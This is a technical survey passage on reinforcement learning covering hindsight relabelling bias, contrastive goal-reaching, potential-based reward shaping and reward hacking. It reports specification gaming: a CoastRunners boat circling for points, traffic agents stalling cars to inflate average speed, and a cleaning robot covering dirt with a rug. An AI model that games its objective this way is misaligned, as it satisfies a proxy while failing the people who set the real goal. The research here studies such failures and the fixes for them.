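Relabelling can mislead an agent when chance affects the outcome. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) construct an extreme case by adding an action that moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there permanently. The action is nearly useless for reaching a chosen goal. But wherever the agent lands, the relabelled copy records that the action led straight to the goal, so HER learns to choose it every time. They also prove that this bias disappears in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, provided that every goal is reachable from every start. This helps explain why HER works well on simulated arms.

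*USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as survivorship bias. If a short route has a hazard that stops the robot 75% of the time, substitute goals beyond the hazard can come only from attempts that got through. The relabelled data for those goals therefore contain no failures, and the hazard looks safe. In the paper's tests, agents trained with HER took the risky route and drove a simulated car through red lights.

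The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule. If $s'$ is the next state and $g$ the substitute goal, then

$$p(s' \mid s, a, g) = \frac{p(g \mid s')}{p(g \mid s, a)}\; p(s' \mid s, a)$$

In the hazard example, a goal beyond the hazard is four times as likely once the robot has got through as it was before, so a true 25% chance of getting through looks like 100%. Schramm and colleagues train a network to estimate this ratio and give over-represented outcomes less weight. Reweighting can't restore failures that are missing from the data, so they also mix in goals drawn at random. With these changes, a simulated robot throwing a ball in uncertain wind succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 55% for HER. A physical robot with a blocked path succeeded in six out of ten trials, compared with four for HER, but that is too few trials to mean much. The correction needs about 2.5 times as many network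 evaluations per update.

### Reaching goals without a reward function

Contrastive reinforcement learning keeps the idea that every attempt reaches something, but it does not compute a reward at all. The approach comes from *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a possible goal into a list $\psi(g)$. In training, the networks see a step from a stored episode and a batch of candidate states. One candidate really did come later in that episode, and the others come from elsewhere. The networks learn to give the true one the highest score, where the score is the inner product of the two lists. After ideal training,

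$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the discounted probability of being at $g$ later on, and $p(g)$ is how common $g$ is in the data overall. If the agent gets to $g$ five times as often after this action as it does in general, the score is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for the goal it has been given.

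In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) made the problem harder by giving the agent the same difficult goal in every episode. In three tasks, a simulated arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins or insert a peg into a hole, and the fourth task was a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded at any arm task in 75 million steps, or 600,000 episodes. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. Before its first success, it learned to move its hand, then to nudge objects and then to pick them up.

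The agent did better than one that practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people. It also beat soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard learning method, whether SAC used HER or a hand-written dense reward. With the dense reward, SAC earned more reward as training went on but rarely reached the goal.

Liu and colleagues used the single goal only to collect data. They still trained the policy on many goals taken from the stored episodes, and results got worse when they trained it on the single goal alone. Their work therefore does not contradict the 2017 finding that many targets speed up learning.

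They could not explain why the agent explored so well. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove, under an assumption about how well the networks have trained, that the policy in effect maximises a hidden reward for visiting states whose representations resemble the goal's. At the start, nearly every state's representation resembles the goal's. Training then lowers the resemblance for states on failed paths, so the agent moves on to others. Once it finds the goal, the resemblance rises along the successful path and the agent returns to it. A small version that used tables instead of neural networks behaved the same way. The effect is similar to a novelty bonus, but nobody has to design the bonus or set its size.

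### Deeper networks and longer tasks

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, far fewer than large language models. One possible reason is that a sparse reward provides too little information to train more layers. Contrastive learning gets a training signal from every stored step. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would support much deeper networks. They measured how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the agent spent near its goal.

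| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm moves an object between bins (hard) | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid runs to a target | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

The improvement often came in jumps. The humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target with four layers, but walked with 16. In the U-shaped maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers in the networks that score actions and 512 in the policy, but training time rose from about 3 hours to 134. Extra depth did not help SAC or HER, and it helped contrastive agents little when they learned from a fixed data set.

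Depth seems to help partly because it improves exploration. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same stored episodes. The deep network learned much more than the shallow one when a deep agent had collected the episodes, but both did badly when a shallow agent had collected them.

With 256 layers, some humanoids learned to vault over the maze wall instead of walking around it. The goal specified where the humanoid should end up but not the route. Contrastive methods therefore replace designing a reward with choosing a goal, which *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) calls goal engineering. The paper also extends the contrastive approach to PPO, which cannot use HER directly.

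Long tasks remained difficult until *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) added intermediate waypoints. Its networks represent each state as a point on a sphere. In the simplest case, the program places waypoints evenly along the shortest arc between the current state and the goal, so three waypoints on an 80-degree arc would be at 20, 40 and 60 degrees. The full method also applies a learned rotation, because getting from A to B can be harder than getting from B to A. The program uses the same representations to choose the number of waypoints, and the policy heads for the furthest one it is likely to reach.

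In simulation, this agent learned without rewards or demonstrations to build towers of up to eight cubes by applying forces directly to the cubes, and towers of five with a gripper. Strong novelty-bonus methods never completed the eight-cube tower in a billion steps, and SAC with HER and other methods fell behind as towers grew taller. Versions of the agent with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress on the eight-cube tower. Park and colleagues gave the agent exact positions rather than camera images, and they warn that the amount of practice it needs would be costly on a real robot.

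## A bicycle that rode in circles: when extra reward is safe

Unlike the distance rewards that failed on the robot arm, reward shaping usually keeps the reward for success and adds other rewards to it. A simulated bicycle from 1998 is the standard example of how these added rewards can go wrong.

### Half of every lap

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist both to stay upright and to ride to a particular place. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing problem on its own. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. The only feedback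 was a penalty for falling over. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. On average, an agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance.

An agent learning to ride a bicycle falls constantly, so it is often penalised for falling. It seldom reaches a goal by accident, because it can barely balance. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. They reported that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

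If the goal is far away, a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle 40 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it 40 metres further away on the other. The agent received a reward for the first half and no penalty for the second, so it could collect the same reward on every lap.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. An agent on a straight track starts five squares from a goal worth 10, which ends the episode. It earns a bonus of 1 for every step closer, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it steps forward, steps back and repeats this forever, it collects the bonus on every second step:

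$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50.3$$

Going straight to the goal earns five bonuses, worth 4.9 after discounting, and the goal reward, worth 9.6. The total of 14.5 is less than the agent can earn by going back and forth, so an agent that learns perfectly will never finish. A larger goal reward solves the problem only if it exceeds about 49. That threshold rises with the discount factor, because going back and forth becomes worth more, reaching about 500 at a discount factor of 0.999.

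### Paying the bonus back

An obvious repair is to charge the agent for every step away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what the charge has to be. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

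$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent receives the potential of each state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Over three steps, the discounted extra rewards are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The middle terms cancel over any number of steps $T$, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ if the episode ends in a state with potential zero, or if it never ends, because $\gamma^T$ then shrinks towards zero. The agent can't influence this total, because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

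On the track, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. A step from five squares away to four earns $0.99 \times (-4) + 5 = 1.04$, and the step back earns $0.99 \times (-5) + 4 = -0.95$. After discounting, the first round trip is worth about 0.1, and repeating it forever earns a total of 5. Going straight to the goal also earns 5 in extra reward, so the two plans differ only in the goal's own reward.

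| Plan | Goal reward | With a bonus of 1 per step closer | With potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.6 | 4.9 extra | 5.0 extra |
| Back and forth forever | 0 | 50.3 extra | 5.0 extra |

Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem give a second proof, which uses the value $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes this value to

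$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a given state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The subtraction is the same for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary, meaning that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment in which the bonus makes a worse policy look best. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards therefore cannot rely on any other form. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular environments. For example, the bonus of 1 per step is harmless on the track if the goal is worth 100.

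### A first guess that experience corrects

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal potential is $V^*(s)$, the best return the agent could achieve from each state, though a designer who knew it would already have solved the task. With this potential, in a deterministic environment, every best action has a shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

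In practice, the potential is a rough estimate of $V^*$. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes the intended way 80% of the time. They estimated $V^*$ as the negative of the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. For a version in which the agent must collect flags in order, they used the number of subgoals already completed.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for a learner that keeps its values in a table, the shaping reward has the same effect as starting the table at the estimate $\Phi$. Suppose one learner starts with all values at zero and receives the shaping reward. A second gets no shaping, but starts with $\Phi(s)$ as the value of every action in state $s$. Both take a first step from five squares away to four and earn no task reward. The first learner's error is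 the shaping reward, 1.04. The second learner's value for the step was −5 and its new estimate is $0.99 \times (-4) = -3.96$, so its error is also 1.04. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make identical updates after any shared sequence of experiences. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between the values in a state, as in nearly all common methods.

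Potential-based shaping is thus equivalent to giving the learner a set of starting values, which experience then corrects. Bad starting values can take a long time to correct. Wiewiora points out that if they are too low, the time needed to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Optimistic starting values avoid this in deterministic environments. For newer systems, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that the theorem fixes which policies are optimal but not how fast an agent finds them, and that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount.

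Even the ideal potential can fail if the agent's initial values are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used $V^*$ as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. An agent whose values started at 0 soon found a good route, but agents that started at −1 or 1 had not settled on one after 100,000 steps. If the values start too high, every action turns out worse than the agent estimated, so it has to try them all. If they start too low, the first action it tries looks better than the others, and the agent repeats it even if it leads the wrong way.

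Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. This changes the reward of each ordinary step by a fixed amount, which can cancel a mismatch with the agent's initial value estimates or with a constant penalty per step. They tested this in Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock between two hills to build up speed and each step carries a penalty of 1. They used the car's speed as the potential. The best policies came from a shift that added 1 to each step's reward. The only other setting that solved the task reliably was the unshifted potential.

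When the potential varies smoothly, the agent can also receive a small penalty for making progress. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from a potential of 0.5 to 0.504 earns $0.99 \times 0.504 - 0.5 \approx -0.001$. These errors cancel over the whole episode, but a learner in its first few thousand steps may act on them.

### The last step of an episode

The cancellation works because the agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses it on the next step. When an episode ends, there is no next step, so the final state must have a potential of zero. If a designer leaves a potential of 12 on a pit that ends the episode, the agent keeps the 12 whenever it falls in, which is more than it would get for reaching a goal with a reward of 10 at the same distance.

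Time limits are less clear-cut. Müller and Kudenko hold that the potential must also be zero when a training program cuts an episode off, but this rule caused trouble in one of their own experiments. The shifted potentials were large and negative, so being cut off brought a large positive reward, and some agents kept returning to squares where earlier episodes had run out of time. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) leave the potential in place at the time limit. They calculate that with a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, at most 4% of the largest potential remains in the return. The same calculation gives about 60% for a limit of 50 steps, so their choice is safe only for long episodes.

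### A test with walls and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested how much the guarantee helps a neural network with limited training. Their agent has to cross a nine-by-nine grid to the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava with one opening blocks the way, and touching lava ends the episode. The map changes every episode. The agent has no memory, sees only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five area, and trains with PPO for 3 million steps.

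They compared four rewards. The first was given only for reaching the goal. Two others added a potential-based reward, with the potential set to minus the straight-line distance to the goal in one and minus the length of the shortest open path in the other. The fourth rewarded every reduction in straight-line distance and ignored every increase, much like the bicycle's reward. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 160 runs including some with other variants. The table gives the success rate averaged over training.

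| Reward | Lava, larger view | Lava, smaller view | Wall, larger view | Wall, smaller view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 56% | 44% | 89% | 94% |
| Goal and straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 90% | 82% |
| Goal and shortest-path potential | 84% | 79% | 88% | 65% |
| Goal and one-sided bonus | 0% | not tested | 0% | not tested |

None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned the task. They went in loops in almost every episode, as the bicycle had. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares is worth about 2 after discounting, while the task's reward for reaching the goal is at most 1. Agents trained with the straight-line potential, which used the same distances, learned the task in most runs.

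Both potentials have the same guarantee, but only the shortest-path potential helped with lava. Agents given only the goal reward mostly failed because they never found the opening. Of the episodes that ran out of time, 88% ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest path leads through the opening, while the straight line may lead into the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over the goal reward alone was barely statistically significant with the larger view but clearer with the smaller one. However, computing this potential requires a map, which many real tasks lack.

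More agents also died early in training with shaping. Lava has a potential of zero and all the ordinary potentials are negative, so stepping into lava raises the potential and earns a positive reward. With the straight-line potential, that reward is about 0.5 halfway to the goal, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the extra reward adds up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy, but an inexperienced agent hasn't learned this yet. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, 29% under the shortest-path potential and 23% with no shaping. For a physical robot, these early failures could matter more than the policy it eventually learns.

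The worst result came from an easy task with a wall and the smaller view, where three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten without shaping did. The three went in loops until time ran out. A possible cause is that standing still earns $(\gamma - 1)\Phi(s)$, which is slightly positive when $\Phi$ is negative. In the failed runs, the agent collected 2.5 to 2.8 points before discounting when it ran out of time, but only 2.1 when it reached the goal. With discounting, reaching the goal earns more, but PPO also depends on individual rewards, sums over short stretches and, in this set-up, how the rewards are rescaled.

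To check, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 so that standing still earned a slight penalty. Two of ten agents still failed, so the small reward for standing still cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect that an agent with a narrow view cannot predict rewards that depend on the whole map, or that the rescaling caused the failures, but they tested neither idea. The failure rate is also uncertain, because they ran each condition only ten times and used one set of training parameters.

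### Potentials that change during training

A designer who doesn't know a good potential in advance can have a program try to learn one while the agent trains. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the best policy stays the same even if the potential changes, provided that the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the one added when it arrived. Suppose a state has a potential of 3 when the agent arrives, and the program revises this to 5 before the agent leaves. The extra reward must still subtract 3. If it subtracts 5, the agent loses 2, and the sum no longer cancels. Wiewiora's equivalence does not carry over, because a changing potential can't be equivalent to one set of starting values.

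Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use this result to learn a potential from pictures. They show a small vision-language model two images from the agent's experience, describe the goal in words, and ask which image is closer to it. A second network learns a score $r(s)$ for each image so that the preferred image in a pair tends to have the higher score. The potential is

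$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(r(s))$$

and zero in terminal states. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the final step is worth at least $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ after the agent pays back its last potential. If potentials could rise to 1.5, the step into the goal could earn −0.5, and an inexperienced agent might learn to avoid it.

An earlier method used such a score directly as the reward, so the model's mistakes became part of the task. When the score is used as a potential instead, a mistake can slow the agent's learning but cannot change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko could therefore use small, cheap models that mislabel more pairs, and their agents still learned faster on two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks. Whenever the potential changed, the program recalculated the shaping reward of every stored step so that the agent would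 not train on rewards from several versions of the potential.

Another approach learns from complete attempts. In *Autonomous Reward Shaping via Self-Generated Trajectories for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Minoshima and Arai (2026) have the agent rank its own attempts by the reward they earned. A network then learns a per-step reward that best explains the ranking, and the agent trains on the sum of this and the original reward. Better policies produce better attempts, which improve the learned reward.

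In tests on simulated bodies that had to learn to move, the method learned faster than PPO, RND and other standard methods when the reward arrived every 20 steps, and its final performance was at least as good on most tasks. When the whole reward arrived at the end of the episode, it still found policies with high returns, while the others tended to find policies with low ones. The method could rank attempts because these delayed rewards still differed from one attempt to another. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, nearly every attempt earns zero, so there would be nothing to rank. The theorem covers a learned reward added to the original only if the learned reward has the potential form.

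*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change their reward or other guidance during training. Bahrpeyma finds that the theory offers little direct help in understanding how a changing signal interacts with neural networks and stored experience. It is also unclear how fast the signal can change before learning becomes unstable.

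### How much practice a hint can save

None of these results says how much data a good hint saves. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved a bound for environments small enough for a program to count visits to every state. They assume that the designer has a rough estimate $\tilde V$ of the best achievable return, accurate to within a factor $\beta$:

$$\tilde V(s) \le V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

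The algorithm builds on a standard one that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. It uses the hint $\tilde V$ to shrink the bonus where $\tilde V$ is low and to cap its own estimate for each state at $\beta\tilde V(s)$.

Suppose the best return from a junction is 0.8, and the left passage leads to a state with $\tilde V = 0.4$. If $\beta$ is 1.5, the left passage can be worth at most 0.6, so the agent needs only a few visits to rule out that passage and every state it can reach only that way. If $\beta$ is 2.5, the passage could be worth up to 1.0, which is more than 0.8, so the agent can't use the hint to rule it out.

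The main term in the bound on the agent's total shortfall, compared with always playing the best policy, grows with

$$\sqrt{|S_{\text{left}}|\;T}$$

where $|S_{\text{left}}|$ is the number of states that the hint cannot rule out and $T$ is the number of episodes. Dividing by $T$ gives the average shortfall per episode. By this term, ruling out half the states halves the number of episodes needed to reach a given average.

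Results in simulated mazes matched the theory. The hint helped most in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and could ignore one side. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Hints with $\beta$ of 1.2 and 1.5 worked about equally well, but much less accurate hints slowed learning. The proof does not apply directly to the potential-based formula, because the algorithm uses the hint to control exploration and does not add it to the reward. The proof also covers only tables of values, not deep networks.

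Gupta and colleagues note that designers rarely use potential-based shaping. Most write rewards by hand from what they know of the task, and accept that these may change the best policy. Rewards written by language models often carry the same risk. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards are not potential-based, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

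## A racing boat that never finished: when the score is not the goal

A reward can be wrong even without an added bonus. A well-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game on which OpenAI trained agents in 2016.

### Circling in a lagoon

Most people see the aim of CoastRunners as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with good racing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

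Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

Judged by the score, circling was the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lagoon gives 10 points every 10 steps forever, while finishing gives 100 points at step 60 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps counted from zero, the two plans return

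$$10\,(0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + \dots) \approx 95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 55$$

Racing would earn more than circling only if the finish were worth more than about 173 points. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because with these rewards circling earns more at every value between 0 and 1. The points in the lagoon come sooner, which favors circling when the discount factor is low, and they never stop, which favors it when the discount factor is high.

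Better training doesn't help either. A weak agent might finish the race only because it never discovers the lagoon. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a better algorithm can find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so mistakes in the reward matter more as algorithms improve.

Krakovna and colleagues also describe the targets as a shaping reward that, like the bicycle's bonus, was not potential-based. That explains the circling but not how to fix it, because OpenAI describes no original reward for finishing that safe shaping could preserve. If the game took back its points as the shaping theorem requires, the boat would have no incentive to circle or to race.

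Jack Clark wrote the OpenAI post with Dario Amodei. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) sees no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a confusing reward that only correlates with being helpful. The incentives are similar, but one example is little evidence of how often such rewards go wrong.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, in a given environment and for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

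$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In CoastRunners, the policy $\pi$ circles the lagoon and gets the higher proxy return, while $\pi'$ finishes the race and gets the higher true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the true reward for those two is higher. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it gives some unequal policies the same score.

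This safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward, so the worse policy now gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every finite environment. Over all stochastic policies, only two kinds of pair are unhackable: those in which one reward gives every policy the same return, and those in which both rewards rank all policies identically. The proof depends on writing the return as a sum,

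$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward is then a list of numbers, or a vector, and the return increases fastest when the visit counts move in that vector's direction. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two vectors, without any parts that no policy can affect, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. If they point in different directions, move the visit counts slightly along

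$$v = \frac{r_1}{\lVert r_1\rVert} - \frac{r_2}{\lVert r_2\rVert}$$

The true return changes in proportion to $\lVert r_1\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$, which is positive, and the proxy return changes in proportion to $-\lVert r_2\rVert(1-\cos\theta)$, which is negative. A policy that takes every action with nonzero probability can be changed slightly in any direction, so there is always a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. This is still true if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because those sets also allow such changes.

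### What the theorem leaves open

If the set of policies is finite and their visit counts do not all lie on one line, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition on visit counts, which was missing from the original statement. The result does not guarantee that the particular proxy a designer chooses is unhackable.

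A neural network of limited size can't represent every policy in a large environment, and the policies it can represent may form an infinite set that doesn't meet the proof's conditions. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a set in which a proxy is safe and another in which the same proxy is unsafe, but they give no general rule for telling which case applies.

The definition counts every reversal in how policies are ranked, including harmless ones, but training passes through only a few of the available policies. A dishwashing reward would rank a robot too low if it solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward often does no harm in practice.

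Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a less strict definition. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under this policy. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. By this standard, a mediocre result is not hacking if it still improves on the base policy.

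### Stronger agents, lower true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined how often plausible proxies fail, using nine flawed rewards they built for four simulated environments. They trained agents on each proxy, varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward separately.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
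|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
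| Riverraid (Atari) | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a motorway from a side road. The true goal is a short average journey time, and the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never merged. Suppose all ten cars would travel at 20 metres per second after a merge. If one stops and the other nine travel at 25, the average rises to 22.5, although the stopped car never arrives.

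Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Tests on a smaller agent may not reveal that it is coming. Longer training and finer control of actions also lowered the true reward in some tasks. In Riverraid, training on a proxy with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm there. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

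*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall as training optimizes a proxy. Training first moves the visit counts in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's. When the counts reach the limit of what any policy can achieve, training has to follow that boundary instead, which may lower the true reward. One remedy is to stop training before that point.

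Designers cannot rely on correlation with the true reward to reject bad proxies. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was positive in most cases, including some in which the agent hacked the reward. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each one's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

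Some of the five failures are more convincing than others. Pan and colleagues designed all nine proxies to be flawed, and some of their "true" rewards are debatable. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It lost true reward on the grounds that people might resent restrictions before they could see an outbreak. In the glucose task, the larger agent reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's expected cost. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse, using health as the true reward and including the cost of insulin in the proxy. The traffic results are stronger evidence, because few people would defend leaving a car on a side road indefinitely.

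### Staying close to known behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues used three of these environments to test a repair. A human driver almost never parks on a side road indefinitely, so training can penalise a policy for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

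where $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\mu$ gives the share of time that a policy spends on each state and action. A state and action that the new policy visits 100 times as often as the base policy counts as 99 in the average. Comparing only the choice of action in each state is less effective. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

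In the traffic task, the base policy's true return was −2,280. Training on the proxy alone reduced it to −57,380, while the best penalised version reached −1,150, close to the −930 of an agent trained on the true reward. The COVID result was less impressive. The best penalised version scored −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the base policy and −2.7 for training on the true reward. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which would be hard to choose without measuring the true reward. The method also needs an acceptable starting policy, and it discourages good solutions that the base policy would never reach.

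### Covering the dirt

A designer who knows exactly how the proxy goes wrong can fix the problem more directly. Osei (2026) combined potential-based shaping with a deliberately wrong reward in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty squares and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and take it to the bin, or it can cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the robot's reward is the change in that count, so it earns 1 as soon as it picks up or covers dirt and nothing more for delivering dirt to the bin. The true reward is the number of units delivered.

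The shaping reward guided the robot towards the nearest dirt, or towards the bin when it was carrying dirt. After 500 episodes, a DQN agent trained on both rewards covered two squares and delivered nothing. Osei reports a final sensor count of 23 out of 24, although two covered squares would account for only 22.

An example with invented timings shows why the shaping couldn't help. Suppose the robot can cover the four squares at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12. If it delivers each unit before collecting the next, it picks them up at steps 3, 12, 21 and 30. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, covering returns 2.76 and delivering returns 1.95. Potential-based shaping changes both totals equally if the final potential is zero. This protects a correct objective from careless hints, but it also applies when the objective is wrong, so covering stays ahead by 0.81 however good the hints are.

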